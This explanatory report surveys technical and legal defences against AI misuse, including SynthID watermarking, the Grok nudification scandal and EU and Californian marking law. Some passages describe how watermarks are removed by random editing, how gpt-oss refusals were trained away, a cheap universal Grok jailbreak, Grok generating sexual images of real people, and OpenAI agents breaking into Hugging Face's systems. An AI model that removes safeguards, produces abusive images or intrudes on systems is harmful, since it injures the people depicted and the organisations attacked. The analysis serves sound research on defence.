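SynthID-Text replaces the green list with a knockout tournament. In a small version, the model draws eight candidates for the next token from its usual probabilities. A secret key and the last few tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for each candidate in each round. In each pair of candidates, the one with the higher score advances, with ties broken at random. The model writes the token that remains after three rounds. The detector later recomputes the scores and averages them over the whole text. Watermarked text has a higher average because the tournament favors tokens with higher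 scores. Averaged over all possible keys, each token is exactly as likely as it would be without the tournament, so the quality shouldn't suffer.

For the trial, Google sent a random share of users' questions to a watermarked version of Gemini and an equal number to the ordinary version, and compared the feedback on about 20 million answers. The watermarked version's thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher and its thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. On a smaller open model, the watermark slowed writing by 0.57%. Google then turned the watermark on for Gemini.

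The trial is good evidence that a company can watermark text with almost no loss of speed or customer satisfaction. It did not test whether the watermark reduces cheating, fraud or any other misuse. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer possible next words. That leaves less room for a watermark, so better models may be harder to mark.

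Google also uses the SynthID name for marks in other media. Versions for images and sound came first, and Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) announced versions for text and video. The Decoder reports that, according to Google, the text version works on as few as three sentences. It also reports that Google has released the text version as open source. Other developers can therefore use it, but someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can easily leave it out.

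### The proof that a determined person can remove any watermark

Engineers have made classifiers tougher year by year, but Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that there is a limit to how tough watermarks can become. They call a watermark *strong* if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without making the output clearly worse. A *weak* watermark survives only certain kinds of change, such as light editing. Their theorem shows that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions.

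The first assumption is that the attacker can judge whether an altered answer is still as good as the original. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that have a fair chance of preserving the answer's quality, and that many such changes in a row can lead to almost any other good answer.

A useful detector must rarely flag unmarked work, so the outputs it does flag can only be a small share of all the good answers to a request. An attacker who starts from a watermarked answer and keeps changing it at random, while keeping it good, will therefore almost certainly end up with an answer outside that share. The attacker doesn't need the secret key or even need to know which watermark the developer used. The attack works because the attacker doesn't need to keep the original wording. A student who wants to cheat, for example, can use any essay that would get the same grade.

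Zhang and colleagues then tried this on three text watermarks, one of them by Kirchenbauer and colleagues. The average z-scores fell from 6.2 to 1.6, from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7. To check the effect on quality, they had GPT-4 compare the altered texts with the originals on a scale from −1 to +1. The averages were between −0.07 and −0.09, a slight preference for the originals. These averages include only texts where the attack had worked.

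Both assumptions seem realistic for most writing. They fail when a request has only one good answer, such as a sum with a fixed format, but then the model has no freedom to hide a watermark either. The first assumption also gets easier to meet as models become better judges of quality, so attacks on watermarks will probably get easier over time. It is less clear whether the same is true of attacks on classifiers.

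Most people may not bother to remove a watermark, even if a proof shows that a determined attacker can. Zhang and colleagues accept that weak watermarks can make cheating and misinformation harder and can trace exact copies. Infostart gives the example of a student who pastes a chatbot's answer straight into a thesis. A watermark makes this much riskier, but the student can remove it by rewriting the sentences.

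Fraudsters and propagandists can use an unmarked model, which is easier than removing a mark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues observed that a person with an equally good unmarked model has no reason to use the marked one. Open-weight models have been good enough for romance scams and political posts for years, and according to OpenAI, Chinese influence operators already prefer them.

People can also add a mark where none belongs. Bengio and colleagues warn that relatively simple processing can remove, degrade or forge provenance signals. A forged watermark could make a real video of a politician taking a bribe look like an AI fake. Signed notes resist forgery much better, since a forger would need the company's key. Watermarks and signed notes have opposite weaknesses, which is a good reason to use both.

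### Marks that platforms drop or don't show

Most people will never run a detector. They see pictures and videos on social media, and they learn that one is marked only if the platform keeps the mark, reads it and shows a label.

Platforms say they have put considerable effort into labelling AI content. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, writes that Meta has worked on labelling since February 2024 and has released a research demo of a tool for checking whether Meta AI made an image. Hamit (2026), in *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect*, reports that Meta's labels depend on finding a standard signal in the file or on the user disclosing that they used AI. TikTok says it has tagged more than 3 billion videos, but this number is hard to interpret without knowing how many AI videos it missed.

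Outside tests in 2025 found that platforms usually failed to label AI-generated content. In October, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight large platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice of its origin, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look. The same month, Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that five platforms had labelled only about 30% of just over 500 AI-made test posts.

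Both tests were small and took place before any European duty to mark content applied, so the platforms may do better now. The tests show that the problem was with the platforms, which lost or ignored the information about a file's origin. In the Post's test, the generator had attached its note correctly, and the cryptography had no flaw that mattered. The failure happened without a clever attacker, and the platforms could fix it without new research.

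*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) takes a similar view in its discussion of image-based abuse. It describes the science in that area as comparatively mature and identifies standardisation and adoption as the main barrier for watermarks, detection tools and metadata. The old view that misuse is a matter for policy is closer to the truth here than it is for classifiers or data filtering, because a mark is useful only if many companies write, preserve and read it in compatible ways, whereas a single company can protect its own model with a better classifier.

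### Why a missing mark proves nothing

If a detector finds a mark in a picture, that is often strong evidence that the picture was made with AI, since a good detector rarely raises a false alarm. Finding no mark is far less informative, because the picture may be genuine, it may come from a tool that adds no marks, or somebody may have removed the mark on purpose or by taking a screenshot.

Suppose, for illustration, that half the pictures in a collection are AI-made and 60% of those have a readable mark. Out of 100 pictures, 30 have a mark and 70 don't, and 20 of those 70 are AI-made. If a viewer finds no mark on a picture, the chance that it is AI-made falls from 50% to 29%.

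People who want to deceive have good reason to avoid the tools everyone else uses, so checking for a mark works worst on deliberate fakes, where it is most needed. If half of a batch of suspicious pictures are deliberate fakes, and only 5% of those fakes have a readable mark, finding no mark on a picture lowers the chance that it is fake only from 50% to 49%.

Widespread marking could help deceivers, because people who are used to seeing labels on AI pictures may assume that an unlabelled picture is real. A company that marks its output would then make unmarked output from its competitors more convincing.

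Marking genuine content would avoid some of this. If a camera signs each photograph when it is taken, a newspaper can ask its sources for the signed original and treat everything else with suspicion. This puts the burden on people who want to be believed, and they have a reason to keep the signature intact. It would be slow to help, since most photographs come from devices that do not sign them, and a witness to a crime may have only an old phone. It also would not help a person who gets a phone call in a cloned voice, because the listener has no file to inspect.

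### The duty to mark in Europe and California

Because marking depends on many companies taking part, lawmakers have started to require it. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers, meaning companies that offer systems for generating text, images, sound or video, to mark the output in a way that machines can read. Systems that were already on the market had until 2 December to comply, so the duty now covers old and new systems. It also applies to companies outside Europe if people in the EU use their systems' output.

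A second duty applies to people and organisations that use such systems professionally. As Hamit explains, they must put a visible label on deepfakes, and on AI-written text about matters of public interest unless a person has properly reviewed it. A spelling check doesn't count as a review. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, noted that under the Commission's draft guidelines a deepfake needs a label even if nobody meant to deceive. People who use AI for purely personal purposes are exempt. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

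The European Commission published the details in July in non-binding guidelines. MediaNews' *Od 2 grudnia starsze generatory AI też muszą znakować treści* (2026) lists some of the exceptions: providers don't have to mark program code or very short outputs, such as single words or captions. Both exceptions match the limits of text watermarks, since the detector needs enough tokens and enough freedom in the wording. Under the guidelines, adding a mark is not enough, because it must also be possible to detect that the content is synthetic.

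A voluntary code of practice gives companies a recognised way to prove that they comply. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* appeared on 10 June 2026, and Reed Smith reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged it adequate a month later. According to MediaNews, companies that sign it promise to combine at least two marking techniques, such as signed metadata and an invisible watermark. They also have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. Until then, a journalist may have to check a suspicious picture with one company's tool after another.

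The European Commission (2026) counted 266 signatories on 18 November. Of these, 103 had signed the part about marking, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The image company Midjourney, Elon Musk's xAI and the large Chinese developers Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek were not on the list. They have the same legal duties but must show in some other way that they fulfil them.

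Not all the signatories are enthusiastic. PPC Land (2026) describes Google's announcement that it would sign as openly critical in places. According to Hamit, Google also warned that overlapping labels and legal notices could confuse people more than they inform them. This worry is reasonable, since users may stop reading a label that appears on every lightly edited picture, but Google also has a financial reason to raise it because it has to pay for the labels.

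Enforcement is split between the EU and its member states. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office oversees systems whose provider also made the underlying model, as well as systems inside the largest platforms and search engines. National authorities oversee the rest. Poland's authority did not gain the power to inspect and fine until 28 October, according to MediaNews. The transition period has only just ended, so it is too early to say whether the law has reduced deception.

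California's AI Transparency Act covers fewer types of content than Article 50 but more of the supply chain. It became law in 2024, and an October 2025 amendment moved its start date to 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. The act covers providers with more than a million monthly users and applies to images, video and sound but not text. Providers must put a hidden disclosure in their output, let users add a visible one, and offer a free tool that checks whether their system made a given file. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and every further day counts as a new violation.

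The same amendment addresses the failure The Washington Post found. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must check for standard provenance data, tell users about it and not knowingly remove it. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones sold in the state must let buyers add such data to what they record. Article 50, by contrast, places its marking duties on those who build and use AI generators, not on platforms that only share a picture.

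Neither law can do much about a person who alters an open-weight model at home and wants no mark on its output. But the laws can make marks common among honest companies and customers. That makes careless misuse easier to catch and leaves investigators with fewer files of unknown origin.

### When everybody knows that the picture is fake

Marking the origin of AI output is a remedy for deception, but some of the worst misuse of image generators doesn't depend on deception. Casper and Mindermann report a steep rise in incidents of "nudification", in which software turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a sexual image.

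The victim of a fake sexualised image suffers when classmates or colleagues pass it around, whether or not they believe it is real. At the start of 2026, users had xAI's chatbot Grok make sexualised pictures of real women. Many of the pictures appeared publicly under Grok's name, so nobody needed a watermark to know where they came from. A label reading "made with AI" might keep people from suspecting that the victim had posed for the picture, but it would not undo the humiliation or stop the picture from spreading.

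Marks could still help platforms and the police. A platform that recognises a watermark could hold back sexual images from known generators until someone checks them. The police could learn from a signed note which company's tool made the picture and ask that company which account was used. These uses are probably why Casper and Mindermann include watermarks and metadata among their priorities for child safety and image-based abuse, alongside methods that remove a model's ability to make such pictures.

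Marking is limited by the tools that abusers choose. According to Bengio and colleagues, altered open-weight image models have become the most common means of making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Someone who has retrained a model to produce such images is unlikely to leave a watermark switched on. For these victims, the EU's new bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent address the harm more directly than any mark could. The bans took effect on 2 December, together with the last of the marking duties.

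## The case for stopping misuse outside the model

A person who runs an altered open-weight model at home gets no refusals, has no account that can be banned, and produces output with no watermark. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think a hosted model would also be easy to misuse, even if nobody could jailbreak it. They made this argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, and expanded it in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It is the strongest modern version of the old doubt about technical fixes for misuse.

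### What the model can't see

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that whether a model's help is harmful usually depends on facts the model doesn't have. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal's email persuades somebody to open a malicious link or attachment. The email may contain only a reminder that a deadline is close and a document needs attention. The harm is in the linked page, which isn't in the model's input.

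The attacker also controls how much the model sees. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a phishing campaign can be divided into ordinary tasks, and that only the attacker's program contains the whole plan. A developer could be certain of stopping phishing only by making the model refuse to write emails. A milder rule would block some honest marketing and still fail to stop careful criminals.

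Disinformation raises the same difficulty. A propagandist could have a model that never states a falsehood summarise true news stories, then add a misleading frame. The 2024 essay cites research finding that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

A developer could try to supply the missing context, for instance by giving the chatbot extensive access to the user's personal information. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this gives thieves more to steal and breaks a basic rule of computer security, that a program should have access only to what it needs.

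Narayanan and Kapoor's last premise is that better places to stop an attack already exist. Email filters, lists of malicious websites and browser warnings work against phishing whoever wrote the message, and engineers have been improving them for decades. A would-be bioterrorist with perfect instructions still has to get materials, grow cells without killing them or infecting himself, and spread the result. They conclude that the main defences belong "downstream", where attackers put a model's output to use. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses the same word for traditional safety engineering. Engineers in that tradition assess a self-driving car for particular roads and weather, whereas work on the most advanced AI models usually looks at the model apart from any particular use.

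The early argument also started from the premise that a system can't see its user's intent, but its conclusion that only control of people reduces misuse doesn't follow here. A spam filter controls nobody, and it is software that people had to invent. So even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about models, a good part of the misuse problem is still technical, although the work moves to other engineers.

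Their argument is also stronger for some subjects than others. Phishing is close to the ideal case for it, because a harmful email can be identical to a harmless one. The argument is weaker in biology, where they wrote that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering "to be sure" of not helping a bioterrorist. Certainty is a demanding standard, and Anthropic's later classifiers made detailed help with weapons of mass destruction hard to get while refusing about one ordinary exchange in 2,000.

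Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. AI-made child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so they want models to refuse to produce it. At first they also listed sexual images made without the subject's consent, but they withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that the model has no information about consent. They still thought it reasonable for developers to make models refuse all nudes, because honest users lose much less that way than they would if a model refused to write emails. Whether a safeguard belongs inside the model therefore seems to depend mainly on how much honest users lose when it blocks innocent uses, and that varies from one kind of misuse to another. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a direct reply, similarly argues that some measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use, and that blanket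 statements don't help in choosing between them.

### Dangerous abilities get cheaper

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She accepts that advanced AI could make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that some people would try, and that one success could be catastrophic. But she argues it doesn't follow that governments must keep such models from most people indefinitely.

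Toner argues that a government can find out who is building the most advanced model in the world by watching the few organisations with enormous computing clusters, but to stop novices from engineering smallpox it has to control a fixed level of ability. The cost of reaching any fixed level falls quickly once somebody has reached it. Toner says it often takes only a couple of years before a task that needed a world-class cluster runs on a good gaming chip. Controls would have to cover more and more people and machines, becoming more intrusive and less effective. She compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until officials have to watch everyone who owns a large plot of land because soil contains traces of uranium.

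Toner would rather use the time before an ability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare. Governments could ready power and water companies for new kinds of attack, pay for defensive software, stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring. She offers these as sketches and says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. She does support a modest delay before developers publish the weights of new models, because it lengthens the buffer. Better forecasts of what models will soon be able to do also lengthen it by letting defenders start earlier.

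*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, by Bernardi and colleagues (2024), defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI ability that has already spread to a given extent. Society can avoid harmful uses, defend against them or repair the damage. With ransomware, for example, it might deter the gang, fix the flaw the gang would have used, and keep backups. Bernardi and colleagues meant adaptation to complement limits on AI, not replace them. One of them, Markus Anderljung, also wrote *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* with Julian Hazell, which argues that restricting access to some abilities will probably become increasingly necessary as systems improve. The two positions are consistent if the restrictions are meant to give society time to adapt.

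### How far behind the open models are

The time available depends mostly on how far open-weight models trail the best hosted ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026. For each day, it took the open model with the best combined score on many benchmarks and found the most recent date when the leading model was not clearly better. It used a generous rule that counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of comparisons between resampled scores. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months.

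Four months is probably an underestimate for two more reasons. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The leading companies also don't always release their best models.

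UK AISI and Epoch AI have measured how far open-weight models lag for computer attacks specifically. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported on GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. The two groups used different tests, so it isn't clear whether the gap is still closing.

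A model can lag further in the abilities that matter most than its average scores suggest. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered a new model from Moonshot, another Chinese company, shortly before the company was due to publish the weights. (CAISI is AISI's American counterpart.) The testers gave Kimi K3 41 flaws in the engine that runs programs in the Chrome browser. It never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker likes, while the best closed models achieved it for 20 of the 41 on average. In the simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

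But K3 also completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. An attacker can keep retrying for little money when no defenders are watching the network, as in this test. UK AISI estimated that a full run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. In a real company, nine failed attempts might well set off alarms.

DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but this did little to hinder AISI's testing, and UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations. A developer that has published a model's weights can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Removing hazardous text from the training data is a longer-lasting safeguard than refusal training, but it can't remove hacking skill, which depends on general coding ability.

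When a hosted model refuses to help with a given level of hacking, the refusal probably keeps that ability from determined attackers for about half a year. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan infer that if restrictions delay access by only a few months, the urgent task is to prepare for the ability becoming common. They add that a government determined to extend the delay would need to control open releases and perhaps what researchers may publish.

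The inference is good, but the lag depends on whether companies keep publishing weights, and perhaps on how easily they can copy hosted models through false accounts. AISI also warned that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

### OpenAI's worst-case test before a release

Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer has to judge the danger before releasing them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI tried to do this for gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. Other developers had usually reported how often a new open model refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates are of little use when users can train the refusals away, so Wallace and colleagues played the attacker. They assumed a technically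 skilled group that had at least a million dollars' worth of computing time and could retrain a strong model but not build one.

The researchers first retrained gpt-oss to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and computer attacks. They compared it with other open models and with a version of OpenAI's hosted model o3 that did not refuse. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold in both fields.

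The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In tests run with SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above the open model DeepSeek R1. It did worse than o3 on computer attacks. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version had not reached "High" in either field.

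A side result suggests that halving the text from biology datasets achieves very little. OpenAI made roughly that cut to several such datasets when it trained gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without the cut. This doesn't conflict with the findings of O'Brien and colleagues, who removed far more in their filtering experiments.

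This is a much better test than counting refusals, because it assumes the refusals will fail. OpenAI's use of the results is open to question. The company gave extra weight to *marginal risk*, the danger a new model adds to what people can already get, and found that on most of the biology tests another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues had not retrained those other models in the same way, so if anything their comparison overstated gpt-oss's advance. But every developer can reason like this. If each new open model is only slightly better than the last, each company can truthfully say that it added little risk, even though the total added over ten releases may be large.

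The test also covers only what an attacker could do with 2025 methods, while the weights will stay available permanently. Toner mentions that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes already published models much better at hacking.

### Checking orders for DNA

Screening DNA orders works the same whichever AI model an attacker used. Somebody who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs physical DNA, and laboratories commonly buy it from companies that make it to order. Before shipping an order, the company can compare it with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins, ask an expert to review any match, and check who the customer is. Narayanan, Kapoor and Toner all recommend this kind of screening.

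The comparison step looks for similarity to known dangers, and AI has made that less reliable. In October 2025 researchers at Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins, and that screening software missed the DNA for many of them. The altered versions differed enough from the originals to look unfamiliar but might still have worked the same way. The researchers told the software's makers about the problem, and they repaired it before the study appeared. The repaired software caught most of the versions that seemed most likely to work, but not all. Because the team worked only on computers, nobody knows how many of the altered proteins would have been dangerous.

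It would be odd to call this purely a governance problem, since AI research created the gap, other research found it, and a software update closed most of it. The update only helps if companies use it, though, and no technical fix can ensure that they do. Screening also can't stop an attacker who takes a pathogen from a laboratory freezer or an infected animal. But a novice who relies on a chatbot for every step is the attacker least likely to have such a source. Screening and a chatbot's refusals therefore protect against much the same person, and one can work when the other has failed.

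### Repairing software before attackers catch up

In computer security, defence outside the model mostly means finding and fixing flaws before attackers have equally good tools. Anthropic reports that in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Mozilla's web browser, Firefox, in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla then sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users.

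Mozilla's pace of fixing security bugs rose again after it got access to Mythos Preview. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits the increase equally to the model and to the company's own improvements in steering models and filtering out false reports.

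Counts of repaired flaws, like these, are more useful than the larger counts of discovered flaws. Anthropic says Claude found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in well-tested open-source software, but finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone fixes it and they install the fix.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (a zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's makers) argues that the industry long aimed only to make attacks so expensive that few could afford them, but that now "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively". There is a precedent for this. Kapoor and Narayanan note that automatic tools for finding flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years and have been free to download, yet they came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have better access to the systems they are testing. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that earlier transitions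 were rough, and that teenagers once brought down leading shopping sites and search engines.

The weak point is the delay between writing a fix and installing it on people's computers, because attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and the model built working attacks from eight of them without human help. Access to that model was restricted, but on 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, had done something similar with Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. So better flaw-finding may favour defenders in discovering flaws but not in delivering fixes, unless software companies deliver updates much faster.

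Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test its safety controls, and gave selected security partners access first. It is encouraging that an open-weight developer did this at all. But two weeks is still short compared with the month of concentrated work that went into Firefox, and few software projects have Mozilla's staff.

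How much a delay is worth depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose that defenders with early access fix half of the remaining flaws every *h* months, and that attackers get an equally good model *L* months later. The share of flaws still open at that point is

0.5^(L/h)

With *h* at two months, a lag of four months leaves 25% of the flaws open and a lag of seven months leaves 9%. If *h* is a year, the same lags leave 79% and 67%. These values of *h* are invented, but they show why a head start could help a browser a lot and a hospital with old equipment rather little. Kapoor and Narayanan say the places at real risk are schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, and they call efforts like Project Glasswing important but insufficient.

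Open models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system which stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue may be right about defenders like Hugging Face, which has many machine-learning engineers, and Papadatos may be right about hospitals.

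### Harms with no later checkpoint

Defences outside the model need a point where they can intercept misuse, such as an email filter or a company that fills DNA orders. A teenager who makes a sexual image of a classmate on his own computer needs no supplier, and the harm begins when the first friend sees it. A platform can remove copies afterwards, but only safeguards in the model or a law that deters him could have stopped him sooner.

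Controls outside the model only partly protect against biological misuse. A novice has to buy DNA and equipment, which gives others several chances to notice. A trained scientist who already has a laboratory passes fewer checkpoints, and once a pathogen is spreading, vaccines and protective equipment can only limit the damage. These gaps are a reason to keep partial safeguards in the model, even if those safeguards fail fairly often. The decision is harder because no one has measured how often the outside checkpoints fail.

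This approach could also fail if new kinds of misuse arrive too quickly. Toner is pessimistic about our chances if several arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption and international turmoil. She also warns that even a single buffer might be too short for the changes it has to cover.

Defence outside the model also shifts the burden of dealing with misuse from AI companies to everyone else. Hospitals have to update their software faster, DNA companies have to improve their screening, and ordinary people have to learn to distrust photographs. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this burden is large. They think developers have a moral duty to bear some of it, since developers profit from the good uses of their models, but in 2024 the two saw no legal tool that could enforce that duty.

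## What only laws, institutions and incentives can supply

A safeguard that works in tests protects people only if a company installs it and keeps it running. Research can make this cheaper and easier, but it can't force companies to do it. In the clearest recent example, xAI (now SpaceXAI) went without an obvious safeguard on Grok, which it built into Elon Musk's social network X.

### Grok and the undressed photographs

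According to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*, Grok added a button just before Christmas 2025 that let users edit any picture on X. Some users used the button, or a short written request to the chatbot, to remove the clothes from photographs of people, including children, without their consent.

Nobody has an exact count of the victims. Computer Weekly describes a study by the research group AI Forensics, based on 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok in the week after Christmas. People in "minimal attire" appeared in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people looked like women. Some of them may have been invented or have agreed to the picture, so these figures don't measure abuse. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center for Countering Digital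 Hate, a campaign group, estimated that number from a sample of Grok's pictures.

The restrictions came quickly once a regulator asked for an explanation. Ofcom (2026), which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. By 15 January X had told Ofcom that it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Around the same time, xAI blocked users of the separate Grok app and website from making or viewing pictures of real people in revealing clothes, such as bikinis. Companies rarely solve an open research problem in ten days, so xAI could probably have added these restrictions before it released the button.

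The repair was incomplete. *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) describes Reuters' finding that Grok continued to make sexualised images of people even when users told it that the subjects had not consented. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that an image generator usually has no information about consent. In Reuters' tests, Grok had that information, and a model that took any account of it would have refused.

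Vergnolle blames xAI's priorities. She cites press reports of internal documents that say Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users. She thinks xAI removed its guardrails or never built them because it wanted speed, edginess and a higher market value. The motive is her inference, but the staffing figure, if accurate, makes it plausible. FAR.AI's test the following summer, in which a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost only $58 to find, is also consistent with her explanation.

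### When a safeguard pays for itself

A company that looks only at its own finances will add a safeguard if

s·H > c

Here H is the harm, in money, that the safeguard would prevent in an average year, and s is the share of that harm that falls on the company through fines, lawsuits or lost customers. The safeguard costs c per year, including any business it drives away. For society as a whole, the safeguard is worth having whenever H is greater than c.

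Suppose a safeguard would cost a company €10 million a year and prevent €50 million of harm, of which the company would bear 5%. The company would be spending €10 million to save itself €2.5 million, so it doesn't adopt the safeguard. A law that made it bear more than 20% of the harm would change that decision, as would research that reduced the safeguard's cost to €2 million, a fifth of the original. Anthropic's switch to a probe cut the computation its classifiers need by more than a factor of five.

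The formula leaves out companies' consciences and reputations, but it does explain why cheaper safeguards may not be enough. If some customers choose a product because it makes sexual images that its competitors refuse to make, blocking those images reduces revenue however efficient the classifier is. xAI had advertised a "spicy mode" for its video generator.

Incentives differ for specialised biological software, such as programs that design proteins or predict how they behave. Fattahi (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, summarises the latest full report from the international panel that Yoshua Bengio chairs. Of 375 biological AI tools surveyed, only 3%, or about 11, had any safeguard. Among the best-performing tools, 23% had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source, so roughly one in seven of the best tools both had this potential and was free for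 anyone to alter.

The 3% figure suggests that safeguards are rare outside the large AI companies, though many of the other 97% of tools may have little potential for misuse. An academic group that gives its software away has no staff to vet users or income to pay for monitoring. It could still leave hazardous data out of the training set, as the developers of the genome model Evo 2 did in 2025 when they excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Funders and journals could require such steps before they fund or publish the work, which would probably do more to prevent misuse of these tools than another classifier for chatbots.

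### The law after Grok

European and British law already covered X when the scandal began. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms must identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that X had filed three annual risk reports, none of which mentioned Grok. In one, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" whose controls were in order. The European Commission's investigation of X was still open in early December 2026, almost a year after the pictures appeared.

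Ofcom had not reached a decision either. In October it said it had gathered extensive evidence on how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report such content and how X handled the reports. It would next decide whether the evidence justified a provisional finding against X, which the company could then contest. National Technology News' *UK watchdog investigates X over Grok sexualised image abuse* reports that Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, and in serious cases can ask a court to block the service in Britain.

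The British act also had gaps in how it covered chatbots. Ofcom could investigate pictures that people made or shared with Grok on X, but not the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service. SpaceXAI nevertheless restricted that service after talking to Ofcom. It later blocked users with British internet addresses from making or viewing pornography there, and stopped its companion chatbots from holding sexually explicit conversations with them. A regulator can evidently get some safeguards by asking, at least from a company it is already investigating for something else.

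The EU closed a similar gap with a ban that took effect on 2 December 2026. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* explains that nobody may sell, put into service or use AI systems in the EU that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, and victims can complain to the authorities or go to court. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that providers may only offer systems with "adequate technical safeguards" against making such images, such as software that detects abuse. The law makes existing safeguards compulsory, even for companies that would lose customers by adding them.

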